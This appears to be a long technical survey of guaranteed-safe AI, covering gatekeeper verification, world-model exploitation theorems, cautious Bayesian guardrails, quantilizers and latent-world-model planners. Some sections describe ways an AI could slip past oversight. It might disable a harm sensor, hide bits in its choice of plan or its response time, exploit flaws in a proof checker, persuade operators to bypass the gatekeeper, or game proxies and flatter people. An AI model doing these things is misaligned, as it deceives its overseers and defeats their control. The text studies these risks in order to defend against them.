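Every veto needs a safe default. Dalrymple describes one way to provide it, the "black-box simplex architecture", which checks actions one at a time. Before each action, the verifier must show that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't show this or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The check from the previous step guarantees that the backup can reach a safe state, even if it can't do the task well.

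### A valid proof and a flooded floor

Suppose a tank can hold 100 units of water and now contains 60. According to the world model, between 0 and 8 units flow in each hour. An AI proposes to drain 5 units an hour for 10 hours, and the specification requires the level to stay between 0 and 100. After t hours, the level will be between 60 − 5t and 60 + 3t. Over the full 10 hours it can't fall below 10 or rise above 90, so the gatekeeper approves the plan.

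Then a storm raises the real inflow to 10 units an hour. The level climbs by 5 units an hour, and the tank overflows after 8 hours. The proof is still valid, since every step follows from the one before, but its premise about the inflow was false. A proof checker doesn't check whether premises are true.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest placing less confidence in a safety proof to account for possible errors in its model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan verified for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1% an hour, a ten-hour plan is at least 90% likely to be safe. Even at 0.01% an hour, a certificate lasting a year guarantees only about a 42% chance of safety. This favours short certificates, after which the AI must qualify again or hand over to a safe mode. ε is hard to estimate because engineers have little data on the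 events they failed to include in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. In the tank example, a monitor would have caught the storm early, because the level after one hour would have been 65 and the model allows at most 63. If the outlet can drain up to 12 units an hour, a backup controller could open it fully and the level would start to fall. But a burst pipe that poured in 60 units an hour would fill the tank in about 44 minutes, before the first hourly reading.

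### Wider ranges and refused plans

Engineers can also allow for storms in the model itself. A standard tool is the robust Markov decision process, which *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the possible states, the available actions and the probability of each next state. The robust version replaces each probability with a set of possible values, and the aim is to find the strategy that does best under the worst values in those sets.

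This protection can make the gatekeeper refuse plans that would be fine on almost any day. Suppose a plan drains the tank at a fixed rate of d units an hour for 10 hours. If no water flows in, the tank runs dry unless d is at most 6. If water flows in at the maximum rate of m units an hour, the tank overflows unless d is at least m − 4. With m = 8, any rate from 4 to 6 passes. With m = 10, only a rate of exactly 6 passes. With m = 12, no rate passes, because the gatekeeper can't rule out ten hours of either no inflow or maximum inflow.

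The model can also be more pessimistic than the evidence. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* uses a common assumption called rectangularity, which lets the worst case be chosen separately for each state and action. For the tank, this permits an inflow of 12 units in all ten hours. Suppose the records show that no ten-hour period has brought more than 60 units in total. With that limit in the model, the original plan would pass, because the level would peak at 95. But the model would have to track how much rain had already fallen, which would make it larger and harder to verify.

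A controller that responds to events can pass where every fixed plan fails. Suppose it reads a gauge each hour, opens the outlet fully if the level is above 50 and otherwise shuts it. With any inflow from 0 to 12, the level stays between 38 and 62 indefinitely. But the proof now depends on the gauge. If the gauge sticks at 40, the outlet stays shut and the tank can overflow in under four hours, so the model must include ways for the gauge to fail.

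Engineers could choose the width of a range by measuring how wrong the model has been, which would be better than guessing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version of it for verification, and it cites research that measures the error this simplification introduces. But such measurements cover only conditions the agent has met, which may not include the dangerous storm.

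### The most cautious plausible theory

A range treats every value inside it as possible and every value outside it as impossible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces this sharp boundary with probabilities. It considers several theories that are all compatible with the evidence and assumes that one of them is correct. Averaging their estimates of the risk could give the correct theory too little weight, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one. Since some theories fit the evidence much better than others, the method ignores the least plausible and takes the highest estimate among the rest.

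Suppose three theories of the river remain after a year of records. The most likely has 70% of the posterior probability and gives the drain plan a 0.1% chance of causing an overflow. The second has 25% and gives a 2% chance, and the third has 5% and gives a 40% chance. The weighted average is about 2.6%, the kind of figure that Scientist AI's Guardrail would use. The cautious method ranks the theories by probability, keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those above it, and uses the highest risk among those it keeps. With α = 0.1, the third theory drops out and the estimated risk is 2%. With α = 0.03, it stays and the estimate is 40%.

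The theorem shows that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set, however much data arrives. The highest estimate in the set is then never below the true risk. This works because real-world evidence seldom counts heavily against the true theory. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

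If the three river theories started out equally likely, a 90% guarantee would need α below about 0.033. The third theory would therefore remain under consideration, and the gatekeeper would have to act on a 40% risk. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below one in 10 million, and some very strange theories would remain.

The guarantee holds even if the data aren't independent samples from fixed conditions. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for the case where they are. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm gives a risk at least as high as the true risk. The result doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

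Both results assume that the true theory is on the list from the start with a probability above zero. In the tank example, some theory must allow for the storm. The results also assume that a computer can calculate the probabilities exactly, but for realistic sets of theories it can only approximate them.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has some of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and each payout varies randomly around that average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and plays for up to 25 rounds. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a cutoff.

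Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 vetoed almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it vetoed very little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories. A 90% guarantee in this game requires α below about 1 in 10,000, which is so low that the agent can hardly play. Risk also accumulates over the rounds. A guardrail given the true list still had many explosions at a cutoff of 10%, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

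### Bodies and minds

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can build the world models that matter most. Dickson points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. One analysis of Mars missions attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure to software. Self-driving cars also use formal verification, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

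Dalrymple and colleagues list screening DNA orders as a possible application, with a limit on the risk that a sequence could cause harm. Dickson replies that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require data about its starting state that nobody can collect.

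Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model has to be accurate but needn't be exact. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and show that none lets the virus in. Each check covers a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which must enter cells to work, and Ammann accepts this.

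This answers the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough. It doesn't show that anyone can carry out the smaller checks with a proven limit on their error, and Ammann says that the wider system of biological defences built on them is beyond current capabilities. A virus that destroys wheat would also pass these checks. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a simpler rule in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably refuse all others. That proof is much easier because it involves no biology, but safety then depends on the board's judgement.

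Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a general version of this point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. With a proof relative to a world model, the problem becomes whether the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that with this one they are at least written down. That is an advantage because outsiders can dispute a stated inflow limit, but it helps less with hazards that nobody has thought of.

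Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing the things each person might do and requiring a plan to be safe whichever of them people do, without predicting their choices. Suppose a worker at the tank can close the outlet by hand. If the model includes this possibility at all times, no drain plan passes the check, because 80 units could flow into a tank with room for 40. The engineers would have to lock the outlet open or assume that workers leave it alone. Ammann concedes that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on the actions of particular individuals. It suits electricity grids and supply chains better, since the behaviour of large numbers of people averages out.

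### Who writes the specification

The gatekeeper enforces whatever specification it has, so the specification determines what counts as "safe". Dalrymple's example allows at most a 1 in 10,000 probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If 10,000 separate systems each just met that standard, we should expect about one of them to hurt someone. Because the rule compares a plan with doing nothing, a plan that floods people doesn't violate it if the tank would have overflowed and flooded the same people with the outlet shut.

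Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to set such limits through public deliberation, and the ARIA programme included research on how groups of affected people could bargain over them. A formal specification makes this easier because people can inspect it and argue about it. But someone has to turn an agreement such as "don't harm the neighbours" into mathematics, and few of the people affected could check the translation.

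Some concepts may have no adequate translation. A commenter on the essay *Provably Safe AI* asked how anyone could define whether an AI has "subverted" a person without referring to that person's goals. The usual fallback is a measurable proxy, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm in normal conditions but stop doing so once a strong planner optimizes against it. They also require specifications that can be fully satisfied, so that the AI has no reason to keep optimizing once it has met them.

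Ammann answers that the specification can simply forbid certain states, such as an overflowing tank, instead of describing everything people value. In the simplex arrangement, the AI's actions only have to leave the backup able to recover. This is a good answer for equipment with well-known failure modes, but forbidding states doesn't help much when the harm is hard to define, as with persuasion.

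### Whether a strong proposer finds the gaps

A sound proof checker rejects any plan that is unsafe in the model, however clever the AI is. But many plans may pass, and the AI chooses among them. Suppose the town pays for each unit it drains from the tank. With a modelled inflow of 0 to 8 units an hour, the cheapest fixed drainage rate that passes is 4 units an hour, which leaves the tank exactly full after ten hours of maximum inflow. A rate of 6 would have tolerated an inflow of 10. Choosing the cheapest plan therefore leaves no safety margin if the inflow exceeds the modelled range, even though the AI isn't trying to cause a flood.

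An AI could also benefit from something the model omits, such as an old drain that empties into a neighbour's cellar. A plan that uses the drain might look cheap and satisfy every condition in the specification. This is model exploitation, the subject of a general theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, and a certificate doesn't prevent it. Bengio and colleagues list a similar problem as unsolved for their own method, where the acting AI might learn to find loopholes in the neural network that estimates risk.

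An AI would have an especially strong incentive to exploit the system that records harm. As long as the tank's overflow sensor works, the data fit two theories equally well, one that harm means an overflow and another that harm means the sensor reports an overflow. If the AI disables the sensor, later data will favour the second, wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α is very likely to keep both theories in the set until the first failure. A guardrail could then block the first attempt at tampering, if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

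A malicious AI might also hide a message in a plan. If the outlet's rate is adjustable in hundredths of a unit, 201 rates between 4 and 6 pass, and the AI's choice among them could send more than 7 bits of information to another system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. If the task is to find the lowest rate that passes, the AI can only give that rate or decline to answer, which limits it to one bit. A commenter on Ammann's post noted that the time taken to answer could carry information too. The lowest rate also leaves no margin, so the specification would have to require one.

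These proposals also assume that the proof checker itself is sound. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* describes a wager between two practitioners on whether AI systems will exploit flaws in Lean, a widely used checker. One expects such exploits to get past a cursory review by human experts, and the other mostly agrees but considers Lean a harder target. People can test and repair a small checker much more thoroughly than a model of a river, so flaws in the checker are probably easier to fix than flaws in the model.

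### What a certificate secures

A certificate is most useful for ensuring that the limit on choice applies to the whole system. If every command to the tank's outlet must pass the gatekeeper, the limit applies whether the command comes from a planner, a language model or a script linking the two. *Containment Verification* (2026) shows how to prove that the software layer between an AI and the outside world always enforces its rules, by treating the AI as a procedure that might return any action. The proof needs no model of the AI or the river, so it can establish that no command exceeds 12 units an hour, but not that this limit is safe.

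The proof also has to describe the machine that is running. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that the circuits in a device match those in its certificate, or that a chatbot on the internet is the one somebody verified. To address this, Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. An AI that can persuade an operator to open the outlet by hand can also bypass the gatekeeper, unless the model includes the operator.

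The possibility that training gives an AI goals is less of a concern here than for Scientist AI, because the gatekeeper already treats the proposer as untrusted. It is still a concern for the AI models that help write the world model, since a biased assistant could leave out a hazard that its successor could then exploit. Dalrymple would limit these assistants to roughly human ability and have humans review every change. These limits address the risk but may make it slower to model anything complicated.

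A certificate prevents the planner from exploiting the model's errors only while the real world stays within the ranges the model allows. Making those ranges wide enough to be trustworthy means more plans are refused, which makes people more likely to loosen the limit. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple estimated that rival developers could agree to use superhuman AI only behind such safeguards if the arrangement lasted less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. Dalrymple's programme was supposed to supply one, but ARIA has since moved its focus towards tools for producing formally verified software and other artefacts.

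## Theorems on choosing with an imperfect world model

A gatekeeper can show that a plan is safe according to a world model, but not that the model is right. Several theorems establish how badly a wrong model can mislead a planner, and how much protection comes from restricting the planner's choices.

### Two pumps and a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the ranking error behind model exploitation an exact form. Let J(π) be the score that policy π would really earn on average, and Ĵ(π) the score that the world model predicts for it. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

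J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

so that a planner relying on the model would prefer the worse of the two.

The reservoir in this example has two pumps, A and B, and the system earns a point for every hour that its chosen pump runs. Pump A never fails. Pump B has a 1% chance of breaking down each hour and, once broken, stays broken. The world model mistakes each pump for the other. After each hour the task continues with probability 10/11, so it lasts 11 hours on average. Always using A earns 11 points on average, and always using B earns 10. The model predicts the reverse, so the planner uses B.

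Each of the model's forecasts for the next hour is off by only one percentage point, but the model still ranks the pumps wrongly. By contrast, a model that overestimated every policy's score by five points would not be exploitable, because it would lead to the same choices as a perfect model.

### Why large sets of policies contain reversals

If designers allow every policy that can vary over time, an imperfect model will reverse the ranking of at least one pair of policies. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all policies correctly, or when all the real scores or all the predicted ones are equal.

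The proof adapts an argument from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which studied the analogous problem where the error is in the objective instead of the world model. Suppose the best policy scores 10 and the worst scores 0, both in reality and in the model, but a third policy really scores 6 and the model predicts 4. A policy that tosses a coin and follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails scores 5 by either measure. This mixture is really worse than the third policy, but the model ranks it higher. If the model's score for the third policy is wrong by any amount, some mixture of the best and worst policies will be misranked against it.

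Many planners use fixed policies, which always treat the same situation the same way. A fixed policy can't toss a coin at the start and remember the result, so the proof for these policies works differently. The policy is like a row of dials, each of which sets the probability of an action in some situation. Suppose turning up the first dial by one unit adds 3 points to the predicted score and 1 to the real score, while turning up the second adds 1 to the predicted score and 3 to the real one. The model correctly predicts that turning up either dial raises the score, but turning the first up by 0.01 and the second down by 0.02 raises the predicted score by 0.01 and lowers the real one by 0.05.

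A small change like this exists unless the real and predicted scores always rise in the same direction, in which case the model ranks every policy correctly. The result holds for any set of policies in which the planner can adjust every dial slightly. Reversals can therefore still occur when only policies within some margin of the best score are allowed, or when the policy must pick one action at least 99% of the time.

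Limiting a planner to a finite list of policies helps against reward hacking. Apart from some degenerate cases, every such list has an imperfect objective that never reverses the true order of two policies, although it may, for example, score two unequal policies as a tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that world models have no matching guarantee. Its counterexample has two states and three policies, which earn a point in both states, in only the first state, and in neither. Every possible world model puts these policies in the same order, so no model can be imperfect in its ranking and still safe.

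This failure is odd because no model can do harm on that list. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for short lists, but it doesn't show that short lists are dangerous. Which lists are safe is an open question.

Engineers can sometimes tell from the predicted scores which of two schedules on a particular list is better. Suppose they know that no predicted score is off by more than 1 point. If the model scores one schedule more than 2 points above another, the first really is better. This test requires a limit on the errors in predicted scores, which the simulation lemma provides.

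### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the simulation lemma in 2002, and Lobel and Parr found its tightest possible form in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). Let δ be the model's largest error in the one-step probability of any set of outcomes, for any action in any situation. If reality and the model start in the same state, their probabilities for the next state overlap by at least 1 − δ. Each further step preserves at least that fraction of the remaining overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ is left after t steps. If δ is 1%, the guaranteed overlap is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100.

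Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points and the task lasts h steps on average. Adding up the lost overlap shows that the predicted score of any policy is off by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With h = 11 and δ = 1%, B is 1 point. The original lemma added the same error at every step without allowing for the overlap already lost. For a task of 101 steps, its error bound is 101 points, the highest possible score, while Lobel and Parr's is 50.5. They also show that a planner that follows the policy the model scores highest loses at most 2B compared with the best policy, because the model's estimate might be B too high for the chosen policy and B too low for the best one.

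*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight lemma to define a safe planning horizon. Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper calls a model ε-exploitable only if one policy is really better by more than ε points while the model rates the other higher by more than ε. The errors in the two predicted scores must then add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible if B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

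H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For a tolerance of ε = 1 and a model error of 1%, H is (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. With an error of 0.01%, H is (2 + √40,000)/2, or 101 steps. Making the error 100 times smaller therefore lets the planner look only about nine times as far ahead. A rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 100 steps. The two pumps are exactly at the limit, since the model reverses them by one point each way in a task of 11 steps. In any longer task that reversal would exceed one point, so no formula can guarantee a longer horizon for every model with the same error.

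The formula is hard to use because δ is the worst error anywhere, not the average error. Suppose rapid switching is certain to burn out a pump, but the model assigns this a probability of zero. Then δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, even if every other forecast is perfect. Testing the model on past records wouldn't reveal the error if no operator had ever tried rapid switching.

### Drawing from ordinary behaviour

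Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has a guarantee that doesn't depend on δ. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced it in *New paper* (2015), and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the mathematics. The designer supplies a fraction q and a base distribution D, which gives the probability that ordinary behaviour would produce each action. The quantilizer keeps the actions that the world model ranks highest, up to a total probability of q under D, and picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to D.

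Because the kept actions have a combined probability of q, the quantilizer must divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. A discarded action gets zero, and an action on the borderline may get only part of its share. So the probability Q(a) of choosing any action a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Adding this up over all disastrous actions shows that a disaster is at most 1/q times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. The same limit applies to the average amount of any harm.

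Let q be 0.01, and suppose an operator's ordinary choice of pump setting causes a disaster one time in a million. The quantilizer's choice then causes a disaster at most one time in 10,000. Over 1,000 choices, the chance of a disaster could reach about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the operators. The bound is useful only if ordinary behaviour is very safe or the system makes few choices.

The proof doesn't depend on how the world model ranks the settings, so the bound holds however wrong the model is. Even if a saboteur had written the model and put every disastrous setting at the top, the quantilizer would pick one only once in 10,000 draws on average, because those settings make up a millionth of ordinary behaviour and the pool it draws from makes up a hundredth.

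Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher predicted score. If no action may have a probability above D(a)/q, the best rule gives the top-ranked actions their maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does. But the cap also limits good actions. If operators would think of a brilliant schedule once in a million choices, a 1% quantilizer would use it at most once in 10,000.

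Harm that builds up over several choices can exceed the limit for a single choice. Suppose a pump burns out only after three harsh settings in a row, and operators pick a harsh setting one time in 1,000, independently each hour. The probability of three in a row is then one in a billion. A quantilizer that draws each setting separately from the best 1% can raise the probability of each harsh setting to 10%, and of three in a row to one in 1,000, a millionfold increase. Drawing a complete three-hour plan from the best 1% of plans would limit the increase to at most a hundredfold. However, that limit must then cover the whole plan, which leaves less room to improve on what operators would do each hour.

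The guarantee also assumes a limit on how much better an action can be than its score. Carey shows that if unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. For example, an ordinary setting might do damage that its unscored benefits usually outweigh, but a quantilizer could multiply the damage by 100 and lose the benefits.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. They did better than a maximizer in all three, but the results didn't follow the theory. Only one task, a pinball game, met the theorem's conditions, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in it. A 1% quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, where it had no guarantee. Each quantilizer was a network trained on the best human demonstrations, so it only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

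### Where the ordinary behaviour comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be fine even if nobody trusts any particular apple. It remains unclear how designers would get a heap they can trust.

Ten years of hourly records can't establish the one-in-a-million figure, even if they contain no disasters. They cover about 87,600 pump settings, and if we treat those as independent, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about one in 29,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a 1% quantilizer could cause a disaster once in 290 choices, and 1,000 choices would then have a 97% chance of including at least one.

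The records also don't cover what operators would do in conditions they have never met. Designers would probably train a network to predict this, and the quantilizer's bound would then apply to the network's predictions instead of the operators' actual behaviour. If the network gives disastrous settings a probability of one in 1,000 when the real figure is one in a million, the quantilizer could pick such a setting as often as once in ten choices. The protection against a wrong world model is lost if the same model also mispredicts ordinary behaviour.

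### Staying close to an imitator

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they use a related limit, penalizing the new policy for moving away from a base model that has learned to imitate human text. They usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, they take the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the base model's, then average over the new policy's outputs. A 1% quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

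*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a planner can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose the reservoir's operators never lock each other out of the controls, but the imitator gives a lockout a 0.5% chance because it can't rule one out. A planner that locks people out 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operators, because it sometimes does something they never would.

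The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computable account of how the operators behave, with more weight on shorter ones. Any of these accounts can be extended with a clause saying that if the river ever freezes, the operators do whatever earns the highest score. As long as the river has never frozen, the account fits the records equally well with or without the clause, so the imitator must give the longer version some weight. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the longer version gets about a millionth of the weight of the original. A planner can wait for a freeze and then follow the clause. This uses up about 20 bits of divergence, or 14 nats, once, and the planner can then pursue a nearly maximal score for the rest of its life without using up any more.

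Improving the imitator with more training data does little to prevent a planner from exploiting unfamiliar situations. Longer records contain more kinds of events, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for a similar effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. When the agent was allowed to diverge from the imitator by 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student fell silent too, and each empty reply earned half the maximum reward because it counted as neutral. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences,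 and later ones added almost none. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model the better teacher 89% of the time.

Agents allowed to move 10 nats from the imitator also shifted towards silence, with moderate success. If the imitator were perfect, adopting a behaviour that real teachers showed in one conversation in 22,000 would move an agent about 10 nats from it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that repeated silence is even that common, so the agents had probably moved further from real teachers than from the imitator. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple but unusual behaviour while staying close to an imitator. It doesn't test the claim that maximizing a score is itself simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned the most reward.

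The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which works like the cautious guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested on slot machines. It keeps the plausible theories of how the operators behave and assigns each action its lowest probability under any of them. If the chance of a lockout is 2%, 0.5% and zero under three theories, the imitator uses zero, and a planner with a finite KL budget can never choose a lockout. As long as the true theory is among those kept, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an operator's action, so a planner is always at least as close to the operators as it is to the imitator. For the same reason, using the imitator as the base distribution would restore the quantilizer's bound.

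The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. These requests become rare over time. But Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator for a realistic system, and they accept that keeping a very capable planner close to human behaviour would limit what it could achieve.

### Three limits on one bad schedule

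Suppose the world model rates rapid switching as the best schedule, but it would actually burn out a pump on the third day. Engineers could restrict the planner to 12 schedules that operators have already used safely. This rules out rapid switching even if nobody knows why it is dangerous. But the 12 schedules may not include one that can handle a flood, and a schedule that was safe last year may not be safe in new conditions.

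They could instead let the planner look only one day ahead. An error in the model's forecast for the third day then couldn't affect its choice. But the planner would also ignore real damage on the third day, so even with a perfect model it might choose rapid switching for a small gain on the first day. The safe-horizon theorem covers only the outcomes that the shortened task counts. A short horizon is therefore a reasonable limit when harm shows up quickly, but a poor one when wear builds up slowly.

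Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) favours short horizons over making an AI optimize less hard in general. It argues that weaker optimization would reduce performance on everything the AI does, which is too large a loss for the safety gained, while short-sighted training need not hurt performance on short tasks. It cites Farquhar and colleagues, who found that short-sighted training combined with approval feedback can prevent language-model agents from gaming their reward over several steps. The approval matters because someone still has to judge the later consequences that the agent ignores.

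A 1% quantilizer would choose rapid switching at most 100 times as often as operators do, and operators practically never choose it. This limit is the best of the three against dangers the designers haven't thought of, because nobody has to predict the hazard or wait for it to appear. But an emergency may call for something operators would almost never do, and the same limit would make the quantilizer unlikely to choose it.

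### How large the reversals are in practice

The theorems on exploitation prove that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will be large. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares worst-case bounds with actual reversals in a small world with three states, a maximum score of 10, and policies that vary by a single parameter. For two badly wrong models found by computer search, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, while the bounds allowed 8.79 and 8.52. For a third model, which ranked all these policies correctly, the bound still allowed a reversal of 5.58 points.

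A typical pair of policies is also a poor guide, because planners favour policies that the model overrates. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) observe in *RENEW* that, in practice, planners mostly exploit the model where it is uncertain because it has seen little data. They suggest repairing the model in those places instead of restricting the planner. A person compares two episodes generated by the model and picks the more physically realistic one, for example rejecting one in which a robot passes through a wall. Training then makes the chosen episode more likely under the model. The comparisons focus on situations where several copies of the model disagree.

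The researchers tested this on simulated mazes, replacing human judges with a program that knew the true rules. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. Spreading the same number of questions evenly raised it to only 93.2%. Each comparison provides little information, though. Without a pretrained model, the method needed about a million comparisons to match what a model learns from 1,000 observed moves.

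If one of the remaining errors is a confident prediction that the robot can pass through a wall, δ is still 1, and the repair has not lengthened the safe horizon. The repaired model may still be much safer to plan with if the planner rarely reaches the squares where the model is wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not how often a planner encountered its remaining errors.

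## Experiments on planners that search a learned world model

Researchers have recently used small simulated tasks to measure how often a planner picks a plan that its world model misjudges, a question the theorems on exploitation leave open. Most of their systems follow a design that Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Meta, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

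### LeCun's modules and built-in costs

LeCun's agent has a perception module that estimates the current state of the world, a world model, and a cost module that gives each state a score, where lower is better. The actor is a planner that uses model predictive control to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost. The agent also has a memory of past states and their costs, and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task.

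The cost of a state s has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost, IC, is hard-wired. For a robot, it might penalise low battery power, dangerous heat or excessive force. LeCun also suggests adding social drives, so that the robot finds praise rewarding and people's pain unpleasant. The critic, TC, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the planner doesn't have to simulate the distant future. LeCun argues that neither learning nor outside interference should ever change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour could then drift.

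LeCun has since presented the design as a route to safety. In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". The lecture *World Models* (2026) includes guardrail costs, which rate every predicted step of a plan. AMI Labs, which LeCun now chairs, also promises planning "subject to safety guardrails". A policy trained to behave well may misbehave in a situation that its training didn't cover. A planner with guardrail costs could still reject a harmful plan there, as long as the world model predicted the harm and the costs penalized it.

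A fixed cost formula doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. The formula takes its inputs from perception and the world model, which both learn, so a plan can score well because its predicted results are wrong. The intrinsic cost is also a weighted sum of separate terms, and the configurator can change the weights. If it set the weight on people's pain to zero for some task, that term would be intact but have no effect. The designers could also choose a bad term, such as one that rewards a robot for being praised, which would give it a reason to flatter or pressure people.

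LeCun's agent can also act without planning. Because planning is slow, a separate policy network learns to copy the planner's choices and then picks actions directly from the current state. This faster mode uses neither the world model nor the cost function, so a guardrail on the planner may not constrain the whole agent.

### Searching a latent world model

Current versions of the design use latent world models, which predict compressed internal descriptions of future states instead of raw images. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that a video contains too many unpredictable details for a model to forecast every pixel. The ideal gas law similarly predicts a gas's pressure without tracking its molecules. An encoder network turns an image into a set of numbers, and a second network predicts how an action will change them. An operator sets a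 task by supplying a picture of the goal. The planner scores each plan by the distance between the numbers predicted for its end and the numbers for the goal picture, and a shorter distance is better.

LeCun's 2026 lecture presents LeWorldModel (LeWM), DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC as examples. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot arm. Its encoder learned from about a million hours of video, and its predictor then learned the effects of actions from under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings.

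V-JEPA 2-AC and most of the other systems in these experiments plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM). In the version that Tian and colleagues tested, the search works like this:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random, using a bell curve for each action.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and calculate its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Refit the bell curves to the mean and spread of those 30.
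5. Repeat for 30 rounds and return the mean of the final curves as the plan.

Suppose a plan is a single number, and 2 scores best under the model. The first round draws numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best 30 draws average about 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the second round draws from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. Its best 30 average almost exactly 2. The search would close in on 2 just as quickly if the model were wrong and the best number were really 1.

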